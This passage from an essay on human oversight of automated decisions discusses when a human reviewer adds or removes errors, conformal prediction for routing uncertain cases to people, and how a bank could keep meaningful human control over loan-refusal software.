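Her review improves the weaker software's results but worsens the stronger software's. At these rates, she introduces more errors than she corrects once the software is right more than 80% of the time. With the stronger software, keeping her would make sense only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 2.25 times as much harm as overruling a right one. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and the bail judges' overrides both fit this pattern.

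One response is to ask people to decide only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the program gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A program that identifies birds might return only "Tennessee warbler" for a clear photograph, and "Tennessee warbler or orange-crowned warbler" for a blurred one. A person chooses when there are several answers, and in some tasks, limiting people to the answers in the set made the joint decisions more accurate. But the system accepts single answers automatically, so nobody would catch one that was wrong.

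On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, taking the officer out of routine decisions would not necessarily end meaningful human control. The bank could give a named manager the authority to change the threshold or switch the software off, and make sure that she knows where it fails and accepts responsibility for its refusals. The software would still have to respond to the bank's legitimate reasons for refusing people, and applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and appeal. The manager would also need regular evidence of individual errors, from successful appeals and checks on a random sample of decisions, because she would no longer hear about them from an officer who reads every file.
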